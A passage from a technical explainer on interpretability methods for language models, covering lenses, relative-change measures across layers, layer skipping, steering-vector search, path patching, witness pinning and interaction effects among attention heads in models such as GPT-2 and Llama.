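The easiest control is to decode with both the logit lens and a tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which mainly uses the logit lens, trained tuned lenses on separate prompts, applied both lenses to the same 100 held-out prompts, and found no sign that the choice of lens made a significant difference. The paper calls this check exploratory because it used a single training run and only some of the layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues for using the logit lens alone because an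 untrained decoder cannot have learned misleading correlations. The logit lens can still miss information because of drift, however, so agreement between the two lenses is more convincing than a clear result from either one.

The researcher should test random vectors of the same size at every later layer as well as at the output, because any large disturbance may shift a lens's output towards the same few words. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped one word for another in Gemma, a random edit of equal size produced the target answer at most 1 per cent of the time. That comparison was of final answers. For a layer-by-layer curve, the researcher can plot a band of curves decoded from runs with many random vectors, and discount any effect that falls within it.

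If the lens predicts the output less accurately in altered runs than in unaltered ones, the cause is ambiguous. The lens may be decoding the altered activation incorrectly, or it may be decoding it correctly before later layers compensate. Training the lens on altered runs wouldn't resolve this, because it would then learn to account for the compensation as well, and the curve would again be flat.

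A better check is to run the stimulus-response test on the intervention under study, at every later layer. If the alignment is high in the first layers after the intervention, the decoded changes at least point the same way as the change in the output. If it starts low and jumps at some layer, the researcher should examine that layer directly, because the layer could be transforming the effect, or the lens could be unreliable before that point.

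## Tracking changes in each later layer's own computation

A lens reduces a vector with thousands of entries to a prediction of the next word, so it may not show an intervention's other effects, such as changes to information that the model uses several words later. Researchers can instead compare the vectors directly with those from the original run and measure how much the intervention changes each later layer's computation.

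### Relative change

The simplest comparison is between the residual stream after layer m and its original value. But the difference accumulates. It contains the original edit, which the residual connections carry along, and every later layer's response to it. To isolate one layer's response, we can compare only what that layer adds. Let u(m) = h(m) − h(m−1) be the vector that layer m adds in the original run, and u′(m) the vector it adds after an intervention at layer l. Then

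h′(m) − h(m) = [h′(l) − h(l)] + sum over k = l+1 … m of [u′(k) − u(k)].

This has the same form as the logit lens's sum of score changes, but with whole vectors. The relative change at layer m is

RC(l, m) = ‖u′(m) − u(m)‖ / ‖u(m)‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length.

The division is necessary because vectors tend to get longer with depth. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that in many models the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. One conjecture is that layers make room for new information by writing longer vectors that outweigh the old information, instead of erasing it. Suppose layer 10 adds a vector of length 2, layer 60 adds one of length 40, and an intervention changes each by a vector of length 1. The two changes are equally long, but each is a different fraction of the layer's original vector, half for layer 10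 and a fortieth for layer 60. Changes in the stream itself must also be divided by the stream's length, because each layer reads a normalised copy of it.

When a layer normally adds very little, dividing turns a trivial change into an enormous ratio. The ratio also has no sign. Suppose a layer normally adds (4, 0), where the first number raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome" and the second does not affect either word's score.

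| Layer adds after the intervention | Relative change | Change in "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.25 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | −4 |
| (8, 0) | 1 | +4 |
| (4, 4) | 1 | 0 |

A relative change of 1 could mean that the layer has stopped contributing, doubled its contribution or started writing something unrelated to either word. A lens that tracked these two words would distinguish the first two cases but miss the third.

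### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used relative change to test whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. In their main experiments, they ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They skipped one layer, s, as in the experiment described in the first section, and calculated the relative change at every later layer. Repeating this for every s gives a grid like the one in the Hydra study, but it measures changes in whole vectors instead of in one token's score.

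For each pair of layers, they kept the largest relative change over all tokens and prompts. They used the maximum rather than the average because a later layer's computation may matter for only a few tokens. The drawback is that a single unusual token can determine the value for a pair.

In the grid, skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet skipping a layer in the second half changed the output probabilities for the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first. This is possible because a late layer's output can reach the output map without any other layer using it. In the terms of the first section, most of its total effect is then direct. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the final one at about the depth where the layers' influence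 on each other weakened. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

The weak influence of layers in the second half may be partly due to the small size of their contributions. In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution was a fairly steady fraction of the stream's length. This fraction dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half therefore changes the input of later layers less. We can't tell from the grid whether those later layers don't use what the skipped layer wrote or just had less to respond to. Adding random vectors of the same size relative to the stream at every depth would help separate these explanations.

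The result also seems to conflict with the experiments on Chinchilla, where late MLPs compensated strongly for the loss of a late attention layer. The models and prompts differ, but both results could be true even in one model. For example, a late MLP might add a vector of length 40 with a component of −4 along the direction for the top token. If an intervention removes only that component, the token's score rises by 4, which may be enough to offset most of an ablation's effect, but the relative change is only 0.1. A grid of relative changes can therefore look almost empty where compensation is strong.

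The depth pattern varies between models. Csordás and colleagues found much the same division in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and a weaker one in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to make little use of what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens. The model began to combine this information around layer 40 of 64, and one layer did most of the combining. A researcher who assumed the Llama pattern would have misjudged where interventions on Qwen 3 32B take effect.

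### Effects on later tokens

Skipping a layer at every token position mixes its effect on the current prediction with its effect on later ones. To separate them, Csordás and colleagues chose a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Later positions go through every layer normally, so any effect on them must come through attention heads that read the altered positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later layers' contributions at the later positions, apart from a few layers near the very top. It also changed later predictions much less than skipping layers in the first half.

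They also ran the subtraction experiment described in the first section, which tests whether a later layer reads an earlier one's output directly. At later tokens, a few pairs of layers stood out, including some whose layers were far apart. These pairs could be parts of mechanisms such as induction heads, where one head's output lets a head in a later layer find the right earlier token.

In a third experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested how many layers into the model a token's information still affects the answer. They replaced the residual stream at one token, after one layer, with an average over many tokens and prompts, and measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, replacing any of the question's tokens affected the answer until about the middle of the model, but had very little effect after that. Tokens needed for later steps of the calculation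 did not stay important for more layers than the others.

The layer-skipping experiments used fixed text. When a model generates its own text, each new word becomes part of its input, so an intervention at a late layer that changes one word can still change the rest of the answer.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* tests whether the effects of skipping a layer last into generation. The researchers skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt, then restored it before the model wrote its answer. They worked mainly with Qwen3 8B and GSM8K problems. Skipping a middle layer tended to change later layers' contributions during the answer more than skipping an early or late one did, whether they skipped the layer only during the prompt or throughout. An intervention applied only to the prompt can therefore still affect the model's computation while it writes the answer.

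The size of this lasting effect is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers averaged each layer's contribution over token positions before comparing the runs, so opposite changes at two positions could cancel out. Also, if skipping a layer changes the first word of the answer, activations at all later positions will differ partly because the text is different. Feeding the model the same answer tokens in both runs would remove the second problem.

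Both studies found that late layers have little influence on later computation, but their results differ for the earliest layers. Csordás and colleagues found large effects throughout much of the first half of the layers, whereas *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* found the largest effects in the middle. Some of this difference may come from whether effects are measured by their maximum or their average across tokens, since a layer that matters greatly for only a few tokens will stand out only under the maximum.

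Late layers usually have weak influence in protein language models too, which predict the amino acids in a protein. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 26 of these models from seven families. Many of the models fill in hidden positions instead of predicting the next amino acid. For those models, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at hidden positions where they had not intervened. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on the remaining layers, and in the ESM2 family this pattern was clearer in larger models. ESM3 was the main exception, with its weakest effects in the earliest layers. The models that don't read strictly from left to right also tended to have a second region of weak effects near the start.

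### Input-related and output-related changes

Another way to map effects across depth is to move the intervention from layer to layer and record the output each time. Haim and McNamee (2026) did this in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, using questions such as which month comes two months after March. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

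They compared two kinds of steering vector. An input-related vector was the difference between the average activations for two months in the question, such as "March" and "April", and they added it at the month token. An output-related vector was the difference between the average last-token activations for two answers, such as "May" and "June", and they added it at the last token. For both, they measured how far the logit difference moved towards the new answer.

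Input-related vectors worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and output-related vectors in the last third, with a sharp switch between them. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month also worked only in the early phase, so the pattern doesn't depend on the question and answer both containing months. Haim and McNamee found the same two phases with days of the week and clock times.

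This fits the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, in which replacing "Russia" with "Japan" no longer changed Gemma's answer once attention had copied the country to later positions. An edit late in a model may therefore have no effect only because the edited token's information had already been copied to later positions. Relative change at the last position can help to check this. If editing the month token at layer 25 leaves later layers' contributions at the last position unchanged, those layers are probably no longer using that token. If the contributions change but the answer stays the same, it is more likely that later layers are compensating for the edit.

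### Changes in learned features

Relative change measures how much a layer's contribution has changed, but doesn't show what has changed. One way to find out is to break activations into learned features that researchers can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a large dictionary of features. Only a small fraction of these features are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The effect of an intervention on a later layer is then the change in the activation of each of that layer's features.

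In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. Some early features responded to the final digit of 36, and others to its approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6. This suppressed later features for adding 6 and 9 and for a sum ending in 5, but left those for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Measuring the relative change in later layers could have shown that they responded, but the features show that the intervention disrupted one part of the calculation and spared another.

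Researchers can also use the features to predict what an intervention will do. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose steps are easier to follow. The largest one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added back the transcoder's errors as constants and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. This local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. But the match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence of whether the two models respond to an intervention in the same way.

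They therefore perturbed both models at a single token and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. The perturbations were changes to an earlier feature, vectors along the direction that a feature reads, and random vectors. One layer later, the predicted and real changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the real change, the predicted change seems to be about the right size but roughly 37 degrees off in direction. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2c, which is 0.4 when c is 0.8.

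The errors compound over further layers. If the layers' errors in direction were unrelated, the cosines would roughly multiply, giving 0.64 after two layers and 0.33 after five. These figures are only illustrative, and the real decline need not follow this rule. Ameisen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy in direction as gradual, but the errors in size as potentially catastrophic, and worse for larger dictionaries. They suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation divisors fixed. In the real model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the divisor, which limits the perturbation's effect on later layers.

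Transcoders trained separately for each layer had a smaller squared error one layer after the intervention. But in the largest of these replacement models, errors grew slightly faster over several layers. Connections that skip layers may slow this growth by reducing the number of steps at which errors can build up.

The comparison is also lenient in one respect, because Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention patterns in the original model too. If an intervention changes where the heads attend, the prediction could be worse than it was in this comparison.

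Predictions about individual features were more encouraging. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the local replacement model's graph and recorded how the later features changed in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A rank correlation doesn't reflect errors in the overall size of the effects, which are the most serious errors here. Their method also almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on another will match the prediction, so effects that pass through other features are the real test. Backup components are a particular difficulty because features that were inactive in the original run can become active and offset the ablation.

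The local replacement model is a reasonable guide to an intervention's effect on the next layer and to which features the intervention is likely to affect. But a researcher needs to run the original model to find the size of an effect many layers later.

### Choosing a vector by its effect on a later layer

A researcher can also search for an intervention that has a large effect at a later layer. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack and Turner add a vector v at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later one as much as possible. For example, the vector might go in at layer 6 with layer 10 as the target. In simplified form, the search finds the v that maximises

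the sum over token positions t of ‖h′(m, t) − h(m, t)‖^p, with ‖v‖ fixed.

A larger p concentrates the search on a few positions where the change is greatest. The objective doesn't include any desired behaviour, and one prompt can be enough. Different random starting vectors can lead to different results, which the researcher examines by reading what the steered model writes.

One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model write out its reasoning step by step. The model's accuracy on other similar problems rose from 11 to 63 per cent. The search found this useful behaviour using only a change in activations partway through the model, without anyone specifying the behaviour.

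Mack and Turner expected short vectors to do nothing and long ones to produce gibberish, but in most of their examples an intermediate length gave fluent and varied text. Random vectors of that length usually only made the model rephrase its normal reply. We would expect this if activations sit on the plateaus described earlier and only certain directions lead off them quickly.

Mack and Turner argue that if a direction has an unusually large effect for its size, later computations must use it. Later layers do respond to such a direction, but it may never occur on ordinary text. The search favours any large response, including one through a hidden pathway of the kind that misled distributed alignment search. They accept that some directions may be meaningful only outside the normal range. The method is therefore better suited to finding out what a model could do than to explaining what it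 normally does.

A large change at the target layer doesn't guarantee an interesting change in the output. In one experiment on a 14-billion-parameter chat model, most of the 32 vectors trained on the same prompt only made the model rephrase its usual reply. A researcher could narrow the search by maximising a particular feature at the target layer instead of the total change, but would still have to check the output.

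The effect also does not identify a unique direction. A follow-up post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, reports many vectors that are at right angles to one another but produce very similar behaviour. For example, if a later layer responds to the sum of a vector's two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect on it, although they are at right angles. The vector that a search finds may therefore be one of many, and its direction alone is weak evidence of how the model represents the behaviour.

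### Compared with decoded predictions

Measures of change in the vectors are most useful early in the model, where drift makes the logit lens unreliable. They need no training unless they use learned features, and they can detect information that matters only for later words. Lenses are more useful near the output, where it matters most which answer a change favours.

Large changes in the vectors can be irrelevant to the prediction. Haim and McNamee compared late-layer activations with the predictions they led to. The angle between two activations was closely related to how similar their predictions were, but differences in length had little to do with the prediction. Relative change includes differences in both length and direction. The cosine between the original and altered streams ignores length, so it is also worth reporting in late layers.

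The two kinds of measurement can also resolve some of the ambiguous curves from the previous section. If the curve is flat, relative changes near zero suggest that the intervention barely affected the later layers' computation, while large ones make it more plausible that the layers' responses cancelled out. If a decoded effect appears only late in the model, large relative changes before that point suggest that earlier layers were already processing the edit in a form the lens could not decode. Detecting effects that are still at other token positions requires measuring the relative change there too.

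Relative changes need the same random-vector control as decoded effects, because an edit that alters the norm of the residual stream can change a layer's output even if the layer doesn't use the edited information.

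## Holding later components fixed to reveal masked effects

In the measurements so far, every later layer is free to respond to the intervention, and the researcher looks for signs of that response. If a later component may be compensating, the researcher can also hold its output at the value from the original run, repeat the intervention and check whether the effect has grown.

In the three-layer example from the first section, removing layer 1 lowers the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" from 4 to only 3.2, because layers 2 and 3 compensate. The result changes if we hold one or both of these layers fixed.

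| Layers held fixed | Final score without layer 1 | Effect of removing layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Layer 2 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 0 | −4 |

The top row shows the total effect and the bottom row shows the direct effect. Holding layer 2 fixed reveals 2.4 points of masked effect and holding layer 3 fixed reveals 0.2, so layer 2 did nearly all of the compensating. Holding both fixed reveals 3.2 points, more than the sum of 2.6, because layer 3's response depends on layer 2's output.

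### Path patching

Path patching lets a change travel along some routes through the model and blocks the others. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace how GPT-2 solves the indirect-object task. Each test has a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is a later component or the output map. It also needs an original prompt and an altered one, here the same sentence with three unrelated names. The test has three steps:

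1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the altered prompt. Hold all other attention heads at their original values, let the MLPs and normalisation recompute, and save the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the saved input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

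When the receiver is the output map, the second step already gives the result. In every case, the sender can influence the receiver only through the residual connections and the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the output map as the receiver and found three heads, the name movers, that sharply lowered the logit difference when patched. They then used the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, as the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had notable effects, and patching them made the name movers attend more to "John". A third round found four earlier heads that supply those four with information about the repeated name. Ablating heads one at a time would have identified important heads without showing which heads pass information to which others.

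This procedure doesn't block all compensation, because the MLPs still recompute. Late MLPs can compensate by erasing less, as they did in the Chinchilla model, unless the researcher also holds them fixed.

The cheapest case is a single connection, for which, as *Observable Propagation* (2023) points out, the researcher only has to swap one term in the sum that the receiver reads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write out the model's computation so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers f₀ and f₁ and residual connections, the output is

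y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input appears four times, once for each path, so we can number the copies:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, we change x₃ and leave the other three copies alone. The first layer still contributes to the output directly, through x₁. If y hardly changes, the connection between the layers doesn't matter for these inputs.

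To test an explanation strictly, a researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads in a small two-layer model. In the standard account, an earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. The paths in this account explained only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding more paths over several rounds raised the figure to 73.5 per cent.

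A good score on this test doesn't rule out backups. Suppose the output is the majority vote of five identical components. An explanation that lists any three gets a perfect score, because the other two can't change the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say the test measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete. According to *APP* (2025), path patching remains one of the most widely used methods for tracing a behaviour to particular components.

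### Two stone-throwers and a witness

In the philosophy of causation, the standard example of a masked effect is a case of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Her throw clearly broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

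One solution is to hold fixed a fact about what actually happened, in this case that Billy's stone never touched the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw makes a difference again. The fact held fixed is called a witness.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to language models, with primary heads in Suzy's place and backup heads in Billy's. Let a be the original prompt and a′ an alternative one. Let M be the components that the researcher patches and W the witnesses, which come later in the model. The effect of M with W pinned is

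Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)),

where the second term is the output on prompt a when M takes its values from a′ and W keeps its values from a. All other components recompute freely. Path patching requires the researcher to choose which routes stay open, whereas witness pinning requires a choice of which responses to block.

Researchers rarely know in advance which components will compensate, so *Slaying the Hydra* defines a witness-integrated score, which averages the pinned effect over many random draws. Each draw selects a set of components to patch and a set of later components to pin. Some draws patch a backup together with the primary head and others pin the backup, either of which can stop it from masking the primary head's effect.

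On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the witness-integrated score reversed the order of the primary and backup name movers. Ordinary patching gave the primary heads a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, while the witness-integrated score gave the primary heads 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The new order matches what the heads do in the intact model. The exact values depend on how the researcher draws the sets.

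### Natural and pure indirect effects

The low score of 0.14 raises the question of what ordinary patching measures when no component is pinned. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, answer it with two quantities from the statistics of cause and effect. Call a the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. For a component M, the natural indirect effect is the loss from putting its corrupted value into a clean run:

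NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

The pure indirect effect is the gain from putting its clean value into a corrupted run:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

"Indirect" here refers to the route from the prompt to the output through M. The NIE is the total effect of a resample ablation with its sign reversed, and it includes any compensation by later layers. (Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the second quantity instead.)

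The interaction, INT, is the difference between the two:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

It measures how much M's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt or the corrupted one. If we add INT to PIE, the terms Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′) cancel, which leaves

NIE = PIE + INT.

Suppose a primary head adds 4 to the score difference ("Mary" minus "John") on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one. If the difference is below 3 on the clean prompt, a backup head raises it to 3. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so the backup head has no name to copy and adds nothing.

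| Run | Primary adds | Backup adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean prompt, primary head corrupted | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, primary head restored | 4 | 0 | 4 |

For the primary head, the NIE is 4 − 3 = 1, the PIE is 4 − 0 = 4, and INT is 4 − 3 − 4 + 0 = −3. The backup masks three of the primary head's four points. Holding the backup at 0 during the second run would lower that run's score to 0, so the measured effect would be the full 4.

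All three quantities are zero for the backup head because its output is 0 on both prompts, so no score based on patching one component at a time can detect it. Corrupting both heads together lowers the score by 4, although their separate effects are 1 and 0. The remaining 3 is a cross-interaction between the two heads, which appears only when the researcher patches them together.

### Why larger changes interact more

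Interaction requires later layers that are nonlinear. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B, and therefore |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. K is the greatest curvature in that region.

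Suppose the stream is a single number and the output is its square, so the second derivative is 2 everywhere. Starting from 0, a change of 1 raises the output by 1 and a change of 3 raises it by 9, but both together raise it by 16. The interaction is 16 − 1 − 9 = 6, which is the product of the two changes and the second derivative (1 × 3 × 2). Doubling the first change to 2 doubles the interaction to 12. If the output were linear in the stream, the interaction would be zero for changes of any size.

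The inequality only sets an upper limit on the interaction, so a large change need not interact at all, though in practice it often does. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six GPT-2 heads from clean to corrupted, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction was negative for a name mover and positive for one of the heads that steer the name movers away from "John".

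Using two very similar prompts therefore keeps the interaction small, but it can also hide components. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, one name still occurs twice, and the induction heads that help detect the repetition no longer rank among the 26 most important heads. If the corrupted prompt instead uses three unrelated names, one of those induction heads ranks second.

### How each measure misranks components

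If interaction were negligible, the NIE and the PIE would rank a model's attention heads in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 for the indirect-object task with swapped names. It fell to 0.509 when the indirect-object task used three unrelated names instead. It was 0.513 on a task where the model must give an event, such as a war, an end year later than its start year.

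The correlation was sometimes much lower in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. In these cases, patching from the corrupted run into the clean one and patching in the opposite direction would produce almost unrelated lists of important heads.

The NIE can hide a head's effect, as it does for head 9.9, a name mover. This head has the largest PIE of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 reduces its NIE to 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Another name mover, head 9.6, ranks second by PIE but 142nd by NIE. Its NIE is negative, so corrupting this head in a clean run improves the model's answer on average. The four backups that most resemble name movers also have negative interactions, and their ranks fall from between 4 and 12 by PIE to between 15 and 128 by NIE.

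A head's interaction term combines its relationships with the whole rest of the model, so it can't show which component responds to which. A negative interaction therefore doesn't identify a head as a backup for the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three of those four heads had about the same effect as before. The clearer backups were other heads. The NIE of head 10.2, whose interaction is only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2, which normally harms the answer, began to help.

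The PIE has the opposite weakness, because it misses components that only have an effect when other parts of the model are running on the clean prompt. Nine heads detect the repeated name or pass on its position, and the NIE ranks all nine in the top 26, while the PIE ranks only one of them that high, at 19. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because no name repeats in the corrupted sentence and the later heads don't use the signal. So neither measure is a corrected version of the other, and a large gap between them is a reason to test groups of components.

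Standard test cases may understate the problem. Researchers often check their methods on models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, because they already know the right answer. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method could therefore do well on these models even if it can't handle backups.

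### Separate effects do not add up

The effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their separate NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. The 26 heads in the indirect-object explanation have about 67 million cross-interactions.

These effects can be large. Patching the 26 heads lowered GPT-2's logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are intact, since patching only those 118 lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the 26 are patched, patching the other 118 raises it by 1.08. In the year task, ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Each MLP seems to partly compensate for the loss of the other.

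An experiment on whole layers found the opposite pattern. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer model that can run layers 7 to 18 twice in succession with the same weights. At its greatest depth, all twelve layers repeat. The researchers removed what individual layers added on their second pass, recomputed everything afterwards, and measured the increase in the model's prediction error in thousandths of a nat per token (the unit of error when using natural logarithms is the nat).

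| Second passes removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 7, 8 and 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| Layers 10, 11 and 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 |
| Layers 7, 11 and 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
| Layers 9, 13 and 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 |
| All twelve | 53.30 | 13.38 |

Adding up the twelve separate effects would overestimate the value of the repeated passes by a factor of four. The joint effect was 15 to 33 per cent of the sum for the four sets of three neighbouring layers that Zhang and colleagues tested, and 96 to 103 per cent for four sets of spaced layers. Distance doesn't fully explain this difference, because the sets contain different layers and the effects of neighbouring layers 9 and 10 were almost additive. Effects also failed to add up within a single layer. Removing what the experts (this model's version of an MLP) in layer 8 added on the second pass worsened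 the result by 10.23, while removing the attention output as well worsened it by only 9.07.

Backups can't explain this result in any simple way. If neighbouring layers compensated for each other, removing them together should do more harm than the sum of removing each alone, as in the example with two heads. A plausible reason it does less is that each second pass depends on its neighbours' second passes, so removing one disrupts the rest, and removing the whole group leaves less to disrupt. Training may also matter, because it included runs with no repeated layers, which is what remains when all twelve second passes are removed, but no runs with just one missing. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have found compensation and say that showing it would require measuring how later layers respond to a removal.

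### Searching for sets of components

If separate effects don't add up, a researcher would ideally score whole sets, but there are far too many to try. *Slaying the Hydra* presents a learning algorithm, JuntaLearner, that searches for sets with large effects. Every attention head i gets a trainable number θ(i), which starts at zero. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every θ(i) and select the k heads with the highest totals.
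2. Optionally choose some later heads as witnesses and pin them.
3. Patch the selected heads with their values from the alternative prompt and measure the loss in the logit difference.
4. Use an approximate gradient to raise θ(i) for heads whose inclusion increases the loss.

The algorithm starts with large sets of heads, which can expose backups that matter only in combination, and then reduces the set size k to separate the important heads from those that happened to be selected with them. On GPT-2, the sets shrink from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1. The algorithm bases its final ranking on each head's gradients over the whole run, with a limit on how much any one step can count.

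The researchers tested JuntaLearner on GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using five tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with subjects, adding two-digit numbers, continuing a repeated list of words, and tracking which box holds which object. They scored the highest-ranked heads in three ways. The removal score is the damage from patching those heads, as a share of the damage from patching all heads. Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains when all other heads are patched. The net score is the removal score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. Each score is averaged over sets of different sizes, with extra weight given to small sets.

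| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| NIE of each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, an approximation based on derivatives | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, another trained method | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The scores in the first row are inflated because the researchers chose the settings that scored best. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner clearly outperforms the derivative-based approximation but scores about the same as patching each head separately. Its main advantage over separate patching is then its speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for patching every head, but it was the slower method on the two smaller models.

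Witnesses contributed little to these results, and none of the three default settings pins any. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised the net score and lowered the other two. By contrast, training on sets that start large and then shrink improved all three scores on every model compared with training on single heads. Witnesses may have contributed little partly because the tests pin nothing and measure what a model does when its remaining heads can respond, whereas pinning blocks those responses during training.

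### What pinning costs

Pinning creates combinations of activations that may never occur together. In the example with two heads, pinning keeps the backup head inactive even though the primary head is inactive too, a state no prompt would produce. Later layers then receive an off-distribution input, and their response to it becomes part of the measured effect.

Using similar prompts limits the mismatch, for the same reason that swapping a prompt's subject is safer than adding noise to it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that after prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small produced another number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to one head's input lowered this to 82.5 per cent, while replacing that input with values from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0 per cent.

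Pinning a component also blocks any effect that the patched component normally has through it. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name affect the answer mainly through the name movers. If a researcher pins the name movers and patches those earlier heads, most of the effect disappears, even though no component has compensated. Pinning every later component leaves only the direct effect, which is almost zero for early layers. This could be another reason why pinning all witnesses lowered JuntaLearner's scores.

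Pinning also cannot distinguish a backup from a component that erases x's contribution. In the two toy models from *The Hydra Effect*, a later component either replaces x when it is missing or always cancels it. If we pin that component and set x to zero, the output falls by x's normal value, u, in both models. For the backup, this correctly measures what x was supplying. In the erasure model, x had no net effect on the output, which falls only because the pinned component still subtracts u. We can tell the two apart by checking the later component's output in the original run, which is zero for the backup and −u for the eraser.

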